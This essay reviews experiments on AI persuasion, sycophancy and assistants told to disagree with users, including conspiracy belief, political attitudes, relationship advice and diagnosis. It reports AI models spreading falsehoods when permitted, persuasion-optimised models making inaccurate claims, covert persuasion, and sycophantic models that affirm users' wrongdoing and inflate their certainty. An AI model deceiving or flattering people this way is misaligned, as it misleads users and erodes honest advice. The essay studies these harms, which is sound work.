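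Information may also explain why AI is more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) attributes the AI's advantage largely to how much information it supplied. When the researchers limited the AI's messages to human speed and length, coached humans were as persuasive as the AI.

This seems to conflict with the success of short replies about conspiracy theories. Those conversations contained 8.5 fewer claims than the standard ones, so if each claim added 0.3 points to the effect there too, belief should have fallen by about 2.6 points less. It fell by about 3 points more, though that difference could be due to chance. The 0.3 figure is only a correlation across strategies, so it may not apply when a model uses the same strategy in fewer words. A few well-chosen facts may also be enough when someone has explained exactly why they believe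 something, while an argument about a general policy may benefit more from additional claims.

Both studies suggest that conversation helps. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, and that a little over a third of its immediate effect remained a month later. The single message in *Just the Facts* came closer to matching a conversation, perhaps because it answered the participant's own reasons. A sensible default for an everyday assistant is to respond briefly to the user's own reasoning and give more detail if asked.

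### Eight weeks of covert argument

An assistant could also raise its objections in ordinary conversations without saying that it is trying to persuade. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

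The covert chatbot was a contrarian assistant on a single subject, opposing whatever view each person held. It shifted attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

This doesn't mean that secrecy made the arguments weaker. The covert chatbot had to wait for people to raise economic policy, which many seldom discuss with a chatbot. The open conversation dealt only with that subject, and it came at the end, so people had less time to forget it. Still, scattered objections seem to achieve little in practice. A focused discussion achieves much more, but it requires people to take part.

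That requirement is a useful safeguard. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. An assistant that offers a debate and lets the user decline is persuading rather than manipulating, and this evidence suggests it loses little by being open.

### What research on human conversations adds

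Psychologists who study disagreement between people have paid more attention to how people express it. A 2020 study by Michael Yeomans, Julia Minson and colleagues examined "conversational receptiveness", which means using language that shows willingness to engage with opposing views. Receptive writers acknowledge what the other person has said, point out where they agree, hedge their claims and avoid blunt negatives. In discussions of contentious policies, government executives who came across as receptive struck their partners as better teammates and advisers. Wikipedia editors who wrote more receptively received fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them.

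The researchers then taught people a short "recipe" for writing this way. Readers found their messages more persuasive and were more willing to work with them in future. These results show how readers judged the messages, not whether they changed their minds. The AI experiments measured beliefs directly and found no detectable connection between rapport and how far beliefs moved. The two sets of results are compatible if manner mainly affects the relationship and evidence mainly affects the belief. Rathje and colleagues found a similar pattern with political chatbots, where facts influenced what people believed while validation influenced their enjoyment.

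Research on two-sided messages, which mention arguments against their own conclusion, is more consistent with the AI results. In a US Army experiment during the Second World War, Carl Hovland and colleagues played soldiers a radio talk arguing that the war with Japan would be long. A version that also mentioned opposing arguments worked better on soldiers who had initially disagreed, while the one-sided version worked better on those who already agreed. In a 1999 meta-analysis, Daniel O'Keefe found that two-sided messages were more persuasive than one-sided ones when they answered the opposing arguments. Outside advertising, two-sided messages that mentioned opposing arguments without answering them were less persuasive than one-sided ones.

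This fits the success of chatbots that answered people's own reasons. It also suggests that an assistant should explain why the merits of a user's view do or don't settle the question, rather than list them just to sound balanced.

The evidence for asking questions is weaker. *Replication of analyses retaining subjects who failed attention checks* (Meyer, Enders and colleagues, 2024), an appendix to a larger study, tested a "street epistemologist" chatbot, which asks people how they know what they believe and how sure they are. In the main study, believers in conspiracy theories became less convinced after talking to it, but so did people who reflected on their uncertainty without a chatbot. Questions can evidently help people notice gaps in their reasoning, as "consider the opposite" does, but they can't supply facts people don't know.

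The findings that conflict most clearly with the AI experiments come from deep canvassing, in which canvassers listen without judging and exchange personal stories with voters. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published three field experiments on it in 2020, with 6,869 voters. In one, conversations that used only arguments had no effect on attitudes towards unauthorized immigrants, but conversations that also included an exchange of stories reduced hostility for at least four months. The effect was small, at 0.08 standard deviations. By contrast, storytelling did not detectably help chatbots reduce conspiracy beliefs, and instructing chatbots to use deep canvassing made them less persuasive on political issues.

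The difference probably has several causes. Hostility towards a group is not a factual mistake, so correcting facts may do less to reduce it. A canvasser can also tell a true story about their own life, while a chatbot has to borrow or invent one. Kalla and Broockman also measured attitudes months later, when the effects of many arguments have faded.

Appeals to values may still be useful alongside evidence. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) had an AI discuss claims of fraud in the 2020 US election with Republicans who believed them. Arguments tailored to people's values worked about as well as arguments tailored to their information, with no significant difference, and both worked better than a simple statement that the claim was wrong. But the AI checked the facts in both versions, so this doesn't show that appeals to values work without evidence.

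### One objection, written three ways

Suppose a user plans to leave a job that pays $2,500 a month and sell candles at weekend markets instead. They expect to sell 200 candles a month at $15 each, which would bring in $3,000. They have mentioned that materials cost $6 per candle and that stalls will cost $400 a month, but they haven't subtracted either. Their income would be $3,000 − $1,200 − $400 = $1,400. An assistant could raise the problem in three ways:

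| Form | Wording |
|---|---|
| Flat contradiction | "This won't replace your salary. After $1,200 for materials and $400 for stalls, you'd keep $1,400 a month, not $3,000." |
| Two-sided answer | "Markets are a cheap way to find out what sells, and $3,000 in sales would be a good start. But you'd keep only $1,400 of it after materials and stalls, which is $1,100 less than your job pays. You could test demand at weekends before you resign." |
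| Question | "How much of the $3,000 would you have left after paying for materials and stalls?" |

The flat contradiction is better than its name suggests because it includes the figures that support it. In *Just the Facts*, framing the conversation as a debate did not noticeably weaken good evidence. Without the figures, "This won't replace your salary" would resemble the bare statement that did worse in the experiment on election fraud. The main risk is that the blunt opening will annoy some users. The meta-analysis of reactance research found a modest link between controlling language and resistance, but this opening contradicts users without telling them what to do.

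The two-sided answer has the best support overall. It explains why the user's strongest point, the $3,000 in sales, doesn't settle the matter, an approach O'Keefe's results support. It also acknowledges what is good about the plan, which should make the user more willing to continue the conversation if Yeomans and Minson's findings carry over to AI. The praise has to be true, so if markets were an expensive way to test demand, the assistant should leave that sentence out.

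The question leaves the user in control and may help them spot similar mistakes themselves. It works here because they already have all the figures. It would fail if they didn't know the market charged for stalls, and some users would find it patronizing when the assistant could simply do the sum.

A reasonable compromise is to give the two-sided answer and then ask, "Have I got those drawbacks right?" This invites users to correct the assistant if it has misunderstood the plan. The ranking of these versions is a judgment based on related evidence, because no experiment has compared them directly and a career plan differs from a conspiracy theory. Tone alone may matter less than expected, since Cheng and colleagues found that a more neutral delivery did not change the effects of sycophantic advice.

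### The same methods can spread falsehoods

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which nearly 4,000 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. Models that were allowed to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, with no consistent advantage for the truth.

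People also rated the AI that promoted conspiracies as more informative and collaborative, and trusted AI more afterwards. A company that judged its assistant by user ratings could therefore prefer the version that misled people.

Large changes of mind were more common when the AI argued against a conspiracy theory than when it argued for one. When it had argued for one, a later correction reversed the effect. Instructing the models to give only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them.

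An AI can make false claims even when nobody asks it to. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the most persuasive settings tended to produce the least accurate claims. When one version of GPT-4o concentrated on facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. When they used a reward model to pick the replies most likely to change people's minds, some models became more persuasive but less accurate.

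The falsehoods don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more convincing. More likely, models run out of solid facts as they try to supply more of them. Makers of an assistant should therefore check its claims and avoid training it simply to change people's minds. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* also reports that chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates gave more misinformation than those arguing for left-leaning ones.

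*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that brief training can help users protect themselves to some extent. But people who become warier of persuasive chatbots may also resist one that gives accurate information.

A contrarian assistant has the most difficulty when the user is right. Suppose the candle seller's costs were only $200 a month, so the plan would bring in $2,800, more than the salary. The assistant would still have to object. It could invent a cost, which an accuracy rule would forbid, or dwell on a real but minor risk until it seemed decisive. If its makers forbade that too, it would sometimes have to tell the user that the sums look right, which would make it candid rather than contrarian.

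## Experiments with chatbots told to disagree

The chatbots that reduced conspiracy beliefs mostly argued against claims that are almost certainly false. A contrarian assistant would also oppose true beliefs, reasonable opinions and private plans. A few recent experiments come close to testing this, and several used a challenging chatbot, which was told to question or oppose the participant's view. People's political opinions became slightly less extreme, and when an AI contradicted their guesses about a medical case, people changed nearly half of them. But people thought the challenging chatbots were biased and enjoyed talking to them less than to agreeable ones.

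### Political opinions

The largest of these studies is *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, in which Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, describes how they worked. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and how certain they were of their view. They then had a short conversation with GPT-4o and rated both again. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions:

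- The sycophantic chatbot had instructions to validate and affirm the person's perspective.
- The challenging chatbot had instructions to question the person's beliefs and open them up to other perspectives.
- The default chatbot had no special instructions.
- The control chatbot talked about owning cats and dogs.

In the second experiment, 1,019 participants discussed abortion, immigration or universal healthcare with GPT-5. The third, with 1,183 participants, used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. It dropped the default chatbot and split the sycophantic and challenging ones into versions that gave facts and versions that didn't.

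The main outcome was attitude extremity, or how far a person's stated position lies from the middle of the scale. The challenging chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group, and the sycophantic one raised it by 2.68, according to passages from the paper quoted by Iyer (2025) in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*. These figures support the abstract's claim that challenging chatbots reduced extremity, although some press accounts reported that people who talked to the challenging chatbot ended up no different from the control group.

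The paper also reports two null results that could be confused with this one. The default GPT-4o did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had predicted it would. In the third experiment, sycophantic and challenging chatbots had similar effects when neither gave facts.

The sycophantic chatbot raised certainty by 4.04 points. The abstract reports that challenging chatbots lowered it, but doesn't give the size of the drop or the comparison group.

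An effect of 2.28 points is small on a scale from 0 to 100. It would move someone who rated their support for gun control at 90 to just under 88. By comparison, confidence in a conspiracy theory fell by about 11 points after the standard conversation in Costello and colleagues' *Just the Facts*. The comparison is rough because the first figure measures how extreme an opinion is, while the second measures how strongly people believe a specific claim.

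A less extreme opinion also isn't necessarily more accurate. Whether the government should restrict guns is partly a question of values, and an answer isn't right just because it is in the middle of the scale. The measure can miss a complete change of mind, because someone who moves from 90 to 10 is as far from the middle as before. The experiments therefore show that a challenging chatbot can moderate opinions slightly without backfiring on average, but they don't show that it corrects mistakes.

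In the third experiment, when the chatbots gave facts, people who talked to the sycophantic one ended up with more extreme views than people who talked to the challenging one. Without facts, there was no significant difference. Similarly, in the conspiracy experiments, a chatbot without evidence or reasoning lost most of its effect. Telling an assistant to disagree probably achieves little unless it also says something informative.

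### Why people called the challenging chatbot biased

Rathje and colleagues found that people considered the challenging chatbots highly biased and the sycophantic ones unbiased. People were right about the challenging chatbots, which had instructions to question their beliefs whatever those beliefs were. But the sycophantic chatbots' instructions were just as one-sided, so people were wrong to trust them.

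Confirmation bias could easily produce this mistake. Someone who already thinks gun control saves lives will probably see a list of supporting facts as a fair summary and a list of opposing facts as propaganda. An assistant could therefore seem fair only when it agrees with the user. If its makers asked users to rate its fairness, they might accidentally reward sycophancy.

People who called the chatbot biased were still influenced by it. Similarly, Guess and Coppock found that people rated an unwelcome study on the death penalty harshly but still moved towards its conclusion. Perhaps people gave less weight to the chatbot's facts without dismissing them, which would be a sensible response to a one-sided source.

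The sycophantic chatbots also made people more likely to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. When people could choose, they consistently picked a sycophantic chatbot over a challenging one. People may therefore never talk to the challenging chatbots that might moderate their opinions.

People can also fail to notice that a chatbot is disagreeing with them. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot appeared to belong to the participant's own political side or the opposing one, and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. Most participants recognized whether it agreed with them, but some who talked to a disagreeing chatbot did not. The researchers suspect that its respectful tone made the disagreement less obvious. The main results held among participants who had clearly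 recognized the chatbot's position, so they did not depend on people missing the disagreement. Still, a very polite assistant might avoid annoying users partly because they don't realize it is disagreeing with them.

### Relationship problems

Braden Hall and William Hart's 2026 experiment, published in *Computers in Human Behavior*, used topics closer to what many people ask chatbots about. Lee (2026) describes the results in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean article about agreeable AI. Each of the 438 participants chose a romantic or relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, another challenged it, and the third was a popular model with no special instructions.

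People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more willing to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth, which Hall and Hart took as signs of greater mental effort.

These signs are encouraging but ambiguous. People often write more when they are defending themselves, and in Nemeth's experiments, people who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons to support their original view. To check whether that happened here, researchers would need to count how many of the extra sentences considered the other person's side of the relationship. People may also feel they have learned something when they haven't, and Lee points out that the experiment did not measure whether anyone made a better decision.

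The default chatbot had much the same effect as the validating one on liking, enjoyment and mental effort. This may still be consistent with Rathje and colleagues' finding that the default GPT-4o did not make political views significantly more extreme, because a chatbot can be pleasant and affirming without changing anyone's position on gun control. The subject may also matter, because a chatbot gets only one side of a quarrel from the person describing it, whereas its training data includes many arguments for and against gun control.

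Default chatbots can also agree with opposite claims. Batista and Griffiths suggest asking one whether movies are getting longer, then whether they are getting shorter. The chatbot will probably answer yes both times.

Developers can change this default without making a chatbot contrarian. Lee describes a test by Lorenzo de la Rosa and Vijay Madisetti of Georgia Tech, who ran 1,280 simulated conversations between eight AI models and users with delusional beliefs. When they told the models not to reinforce a belief just to please the user, replies that affirmed the delusions fell by 73.8%. Having the model also check its answer before replying increased the reduction to 77%. The instruction not to reinforce beliefs is closer to what a candid assistant would need, because it discourages unwarranted agreement without requiring disagreement. However, the users were simulated, so the test doesn't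 show how real people would react.

In an experiment Iyer describes, Cheng and colleagues had real people chat with an AI about a conflict in their own lives. Those who talked to a sycophantic AI felt more in the right and were less willing to repair the relationship than those who talked to a less agreeable one. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective. A useful way to object to someone's account of a quarrel may therefore be to remind them what the other person might say.

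### What advisers do when nobody tells them to disagree

People might dislike chatbots that challenge them because outright challenges are rare in ordinary advice. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared AI advisers with human ones in live text chats. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of it they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, others with another participant, and a control group got no advice. The AI and the human advisers had similar instructions, which did not ask them to agree or disagree. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

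| | AI adviser | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed what the person planned to do | 87% | 47% |
| Challenged it outright | 0% | 3% |
| Words written per conversation | 525 | 64.5 |
| Average donation suggested, if any | £36.70 | £35.90 |
| Average final donation | £25.80 | £28.30 |

People without an adviser gave £30.40 on average, and none of the differences in final donations was significant. Advice didn't significantly change people's confidence in their decisions either.

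The human figures matter because earlier comparisons relied heavily on Reddit, where people expect arguments. In these private chats, human advisers affirmed people's plans less often than the AI did, but almost never challenged them outright. A chatbot that opposes every plan would therefore behave unlike both ordinary human advisers and ordinary chatbots. However, agreeing was unusually easy in this setting because nobody can be factually wrong about how much of their own prize to give away, and friends discussing a bad investment might be blunter.

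When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested giving about £37 on average, nearly the same as the human advisers. The researchers think the model accommodated each user's perspective. If it had kept recommending £97, it would have disagreed with almost everyone.

The more people felt that an adviser agreed with them, the less manipulative they thought it was. The correlation was about −.4 for both AI and human advisers, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. The researchers also did not randomly assign advisers to agree or disagree, so people who already trusted an adviser may have remembered more agreement than there was.

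People also judged advisers on more than agreement. They rated the AI much higher than human advisers for rationality and trustworthiness, and it gave more facts and explained its recommendations more often. Among those who had talked to the AI, trust correlated weakly with perceived agreement (.22) and strongly with perceived rationality (.80). An assistant that disagrees may therefore keep much of its users' trust if they find its reasoning sound.

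### An AI that contradicts a diagnosis

In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) tested contradiction online, using questions with correct answers. Each of the 81 participants read eight short descriptions of a patient's symptoms. For each one, they chose the most likely of three diagnoses, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and listened to a recommendation from what they believed was an AI symptom checker. Then they chose a diagnosis and rated their confidence again.

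The researchers wrote all the recommendations beforehand. Each gave a diagnosis and a brief reason, for example that the symptoms had begun straight after a large meal. Half confirmed the person's choice and half contradicted it, whether or not the choice was right. This makes the experiment a good test of automatic contradiction, although people couldn't learn to expect an objection because the AI agreed half the time.

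People changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2% when it agreed. They also took longer to make their final choice after a contradiction, averaging 6.0 seconds instead of 2.7. Whether the AI's voice was warm and human-like or flat and mechanical made no distinguishable difference to these effects, although people noticed the difference between the voices and found the human-like one more trustworthy.

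The effect on confidence was less even:

| What happened | Cases | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI agreed | 324 | +0.96 |
| AI disagreed, person kept their diagnosis | 176 | −0.36 |
| AI disagreed, person switched | 148 | +0.24 |

Confidence fell by an average of only 0.09 across all the contradictions, but this average combines two groups. People who kept their diagnosis became less sure of it, while people who switched were slightly surer of the new diagnosis than they had been of the old one. Researchers who measured only average confidence could wrongly conclude that contradiction has no effect.

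Agreement raised confidence much more than disagreement lowered it, which Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret as confirmation bias, but a perfectly rational person could show the same pattern. Suppose someone gives diagnosis A a 60% chance and B and C 20% each, and thinks the AI picks the right diagnosis 70% of the time and each wrong one 15% of the time. If the AI picks A, the chance of A rises to 87.5% by Bayes' rule. If it picks B, the chance of A drops to about 35% and the chance of B rises to 54%, so the person should switch to B. Their confidence in their chosen diagnosis rises by 27.5 points after agreement but falls by only 6 after disagreement.

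The researchers found a similar gap in confidence when they looked only at people who had kept their first diagnosis. This is better evidence of bias, but people who keep a diagnosis after the AI contradicts it probably trust the AI less or were already surer. That makes them a poor comparison with everyone whose diagnosis the AI confirmed. Some confirmation bias may still be present, but the clearer result is that people were very willing to give up their own judgment.

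That willingness would make a contrarian assistant dangerous. Suppose 80 out of 100 people have chosen the right diagnosis, and the assistant contradicts everyone by recommending one of the other two diagnoses at random. If 45.7% follow it, about 37 people would abandon a correct diagnosis and only about five would switch from a wrong one to the right one, leaving 48 people who are right. Real losses might be smaller, because people may defend a correct diagnosis more firmly than a wrong one. The experiment can't show whether they do, because the researchers did not score the diagnoses as right or wrong.

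The participants were also judging a stranger's symptoms rather than their own, 85% of them were under 35, and the researchers, who are not doctors, wrote the cases themselves. Someone who fears they have a serious illness might cling to a reassuring explanation, or might trust their sense of their own body over what an AI told them.

### Why the subject matters

The studies measured different things, which explains part of the contrast between a 46% switching rate and a political shift of about two points. A small change in belief can flip a choice among three diagnoses. Someone who thinks A is 40% likely and B 35% needs only a slight shift toward B to change their answer, but the same shift would look small on a sliding scale. People were also unsure of their diagnoses to begin with, rating their confidence at about 4.4 out of 7 on average.

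But people probably have better reasons to follow an AI on some subjects than on others. Most people know little medicine and would expect a symptom checker to know more, so its disagreement is strong evidence that they are wrong. On abortion, they already know that millions of people disagree with them, and they learn little from one more objection unless it contains a fact they hadn't heard. This also helps explain why AI could weaken conspiracy beliefs. Those beliefs rest on specific claims about events, and the model could often produce evidence people had never seen.

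An AI has the least information when the dilemma is personal, such as an argument with a partner, because it has only the account of a user who knows far more about the relationship. A user who hears "perhaps you were unfair" can reasonably reply that the AI wasn't there. The objection may also feel like a judgment of their character, which a correction about indigestion doesn't. The assistant should ask about the other person's side before objecting if the problem is missing information, and choose its words more carefully if the problem is hurt feelings. An experiment could separate the two problems by having people bring a quarrel between two strangers, since their own character wouldn't be in question.

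How much people have to lose by changing their mind probably matters too. Switching diagnosis took a few seconds and had no consequences. People who change their mind about immigration may have to disagree with their friends, and people who admit they were wrong in a relationship may have to apologize. Better evidence doesn't remove these reasons to resist, so theories of motivated reasoning may apply better to personal and political beliefs than to guesses about a stranger's stomach pain.

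### Are low ratings a sign of reactance?

A person can enjoy a conversation less, or prefer another chatbot, without feeling the anger and sense of threat that reactance involves. Similarly, students might prefer an easy teacher to a demanding one without believing that the demanding one wants to control them.

In Hall and Hart's experiment, people responded to the default chatbot much as they did to the validating one, so the challenging chatbot probably seemed less pleasant than an ordinary assistant, not just less pleasant than a flattering one. That is a drawback, but the behaviour of the people who used the challenging chatbot doesn't look much like reactance. They wrote more and felt that they had learned something, whereas angry people might be expected to give short answers or dismiss the conversation as useless.

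The political results are also evidence against strong reactance. If people had felt pressured by the chatbot, many would likely have defended their position more firmly, but on average their views became less extreme. A minority may still have reacted badly. The charge of bias looks more like discounting the source, which people can do calmly.

Maier and colleagues found the strongest hint of something like reactance, because suspecting an adviser of manipulation is close to feeling that it threatens one's freedom to decide. People who perceived less agreement were also somewhat more annoyed, although this correlation was weaker (−.18 for the AI and −.30 for human advisers). Annoyance was low overall, and the advisers hardly ever challenged anyone, so the study doesn't establish how people react to a chatbot that does so constantly. The researchers included a three-item reactance scale but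 did not report its scores among the ratings of the advisers.

A direct test of reactance would give everyone the same counterevidence, vary only how forcefully the chatbot presents it, and measure perceived threat and anger right afterwards. If the forceful version made people angrier and less persuaded, reactance would be a good explanation. If both versions got equally poor ratings without making anyone angry, the ratings would simply reflect that people enjoy agreement more, and gentler wording would do little to make a challenging chatbot popular.

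## Experiments on whether users keep or leave a challenging chatbot

The low ratings of challenging chatbots don't show whether a contrarian assistant would keep its users, because people may keep using a chatbot they enjoy less. Experiments that come closer to measuring this mostly find that people prefer a chatbot that affirms them to one that questions or disapproves of them. But people don't seem to want more agreement than ordinary assistants give, and a sizeable minority want less.

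### Four measures of switching

Researchers have used four measures, listed here from the strongest evidence about switching to the weakest:

1. People try several chatbots and choose one. This is the closest to switching, especially if they then have to use the one they chose.
2. People drop out. In daily life, this would be the best evidence of all, but people in a paid study have a reason to stay and usually no other chatbot to go to.
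3. People say how likely they are to use the chatbot again. Saying so costs nothing, and they may never act on it.
4. People rate how much they liked or trusted the chatbot. They may still keep one they find tiresome because it writes better code than its rivals, or leave one they like because another is cheaper.

### Approval against disapproval

The best-known evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an expanded version of which appeared in *Science* in March 2026. The researchers first measured how often 11 AI models approved of what users had done, using 3,027 requests for personal advice that a Reddit user or a professional columnist had already answered. The humans approved 39% of the time. The models' average was 48 percentage points higher, at about 87%, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy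 makes people less likely to apologize*.

News reports often say that AI affirms users "49% more often" than humans do. That figure seems to be a gap in percentage points, which would make the AI rate on these requests more than twice the human rate. The rates exclude answers that took no clear side, which were most of a typical model's answers, but Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted those answers in other ways.

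The models also judged 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases, with rates ranging from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen. The human rate was 0% because the researchers had picked only posts where Reddit had judged the writer at fault.

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected in a letter to *Science* that Reddit users may be a poor stand-in for the people someone would normally ask, and that humans are often sycophantic too. Cheng and colleagues replied that no single human comparison is perfect, that they wanted the judgment of outsiders with no stake in the conflict, and that paid online workers had given similar judgments. They left open whether friends and relatives would respond more like the AI. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, a blog post by Simanaitis (2026), quotes both the letter and the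 reply.

The gap also appeared in Maier and colleagues' private chats, which did not rely on Reddit. In any case, the objection applies only to the claim that AI is more agreeable than people, not to the experiments on users, which compared one AI response with another.

The version published in *Science* reports three such experiments, with 2,405 participants in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the participants' actions as justified and morally acceptable, and another, which they call non-sycophantic, to treat those actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The second version was therefore contrarian for anyone who believed they had behaved well.

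People rated the approving chatbot's responses 9% higher for quality, and trusted its competence 8% more and its morals 9% more. They also rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 0.61 points higher on a seven-point scale, or 13%, which implies averages of about 5.3 for the approving chatbot and 4.7 for the disapproving one. So even after eight rounds of disapproval, people were on average slightly more willing than unwilling to come back.

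Users can't easily protect themselves by looking for a more objective chatbot. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that people considered the two kinds of AI equally objective. One reason may be that the models seldom told users outright that they were right. When a user asked about having told a girlfriend for two years, falsely, that they were unemployed, a model called this "unconventional" but attributed it to a genuine desire to understand the relationship. By contrast, people who used political chatbots thought the challenging ones were biased. Perhaps bias is easier to suspect when everyone already knows both sides of an argument.

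### What a neutral tone changed

People may have responded this way simply because they liked the friendlier chatbot. Cheng and colleagues tested this with 804 people, who each imagined being in a conflict and read one AI response to it. The response either approved or disapproved, and was written in a machine-like style or the style of a close friend.

Style did not significantly affect how strongly people believed they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. In another experiment, telling people whether a response came from an AI or a human didn't protect them from its influence.

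However, style did affect whether people wanted to come back. Approval raised their stated likelihood of returning by 0.83 points over disapproval when the chatbot was machine-like, but by only about 0.26 when it was friendly. The difference between those gaps barely reached statistical significance, so it needs replication. If it is real, a friendly chatbot that disapproves would lose fewer users than a machine-like one, even though its friendliness wouldn't change their view of the quarrel.

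### A choice between three chatbots

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 US adults compare three versions of GPT-4o. Each person described a personal situation and exchanged three rounds of messages about it with each version. A sycophantic version supported the person's views, a neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and a challenging one questioned the person's views and gave counterarguments. The researchers gave all three the same instructions on tone, labelled them only A, B and C, and shuffled the order.

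When people were asked which version they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third or so expected if they had no preference. The neutral and challenging versions split the rest fairly evenly. The study's test statistic implies that one got 25.0% and the other 20.4%, but the challenging version's share could be either figure.

People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely to say it understood them best. They were also more likely than those who chose the challenging chatbot to say it was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. The three groups were about equally likely to say they had chosen the chatbot with the most useful advice, so they differed less over usefulness than over what else they wanted from the conversation.

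This is better evidence than a rating because people had tried the alternatives. It also agrees with Rathje and colleagues' political experiments, where people consistently picked a sycophantic chatbot over a challenging one. But three rounds give only a first impression, and the choice had no consequences for participants. With longer use, people might come to value a challenging chatbot they first found hard work, or tire of one they first admired.

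### Three weeks with an assigned chatbot

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a longer experiment, in which they randomly assigned 1,364 people to the sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to a control group without one. Over three weeks, those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics where people were considering or had done something possibly unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, because approval could do harm in those cases.

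Throughout the study, people who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than people who used either of the other two chatbots. Their sense of being understood also grew over the three weeks, even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. They became almost as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family.

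Yet people did not leave the challenging chatbot in significantly greater numbers. Across the three chatbot groups, 15.7% failed to complete all 12 sessions (p = .36 for the difference between groups). With roughly 340 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of five percentage points, but a very large one would have been obvious.

The payments make this result hard to apply to ordinary use. Participants earned a median of about $12 an hour, plus a $10 bonus for completing every session. Those who disliked the challenging chatbot could avoid it only by giving up money, and they couldn't switch to a more agreeable one. At home, they could quickly switch to a rival app without losing anything. The dropout rate therefore shows that the chatbot wasn't unpleasant enough to make people give up their pay, but it doesn't show that they would choose to use it.

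Payment could also explain why dropout did not follow the ratings. If most people who quit were busy or forgot a session, dropout would have been similar for every chatbot. Researchers could learn more by paying people only for answering surveys, letting them use the chatbot as much or as little as they liked, and keeping it available after the last payment. People who came back after that payment would be doing so for the chatbot itself.

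### Decisions with money at stake

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. About 1,500 US adults each faced ten of 30 decisions taken from economics and related fields, most with real money at stake. The decisions included dividing $3 between themselves and a stranger, investing in a fund and estimating a tax bill. For each one, participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without help or after talking to one of two chatbots for about three minutes.

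The default chatbot had instructions meant to make it resemble a product such as ChatGPT. The more sycophantic one had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. On average, 62% of the default chatbot's arguments supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one.

The default chatbot brought people's choices closer together, although 82% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed predicted that such one-sided advice would push people further in the direction they were already leaning. Without a chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up about 1.03 standard deviations apart. Talking to the default chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth. In tasks with a correct answer, it also reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic chatbot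 left the gap about the same.

The likely explanation is that 38% of the default chatbot's arguments still opposed the user. People leaning towards a choice have probably already thought of some reasons for it, so a neglected reason against it may influence them more than another reason in its favour. Conlon and Schwardmann found little support for other explanations, such as the extra time people spent thinking. If they are right, an assistant can counter some one-sided thinking while agreeing with the user overall.

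### How the choice to keep a chatbot worked

After each conversation, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it was and said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a future conversation. They knew that chatbots could differ in style, but not how.

This choice was incentivized, meaning that it could affect which chatbot participants got. The researchers randomly selected 1% of participants and carried out one of their choices in their last conversation. Those who had asked for the same chatbot got it again, and those who had asked for a different one got the other model with the other instructions. Since participants couldn't know which choice would count, they did best by answering honestly every time. Without this incentive, people may say what sounds admirable, such as that they want tough criticism.

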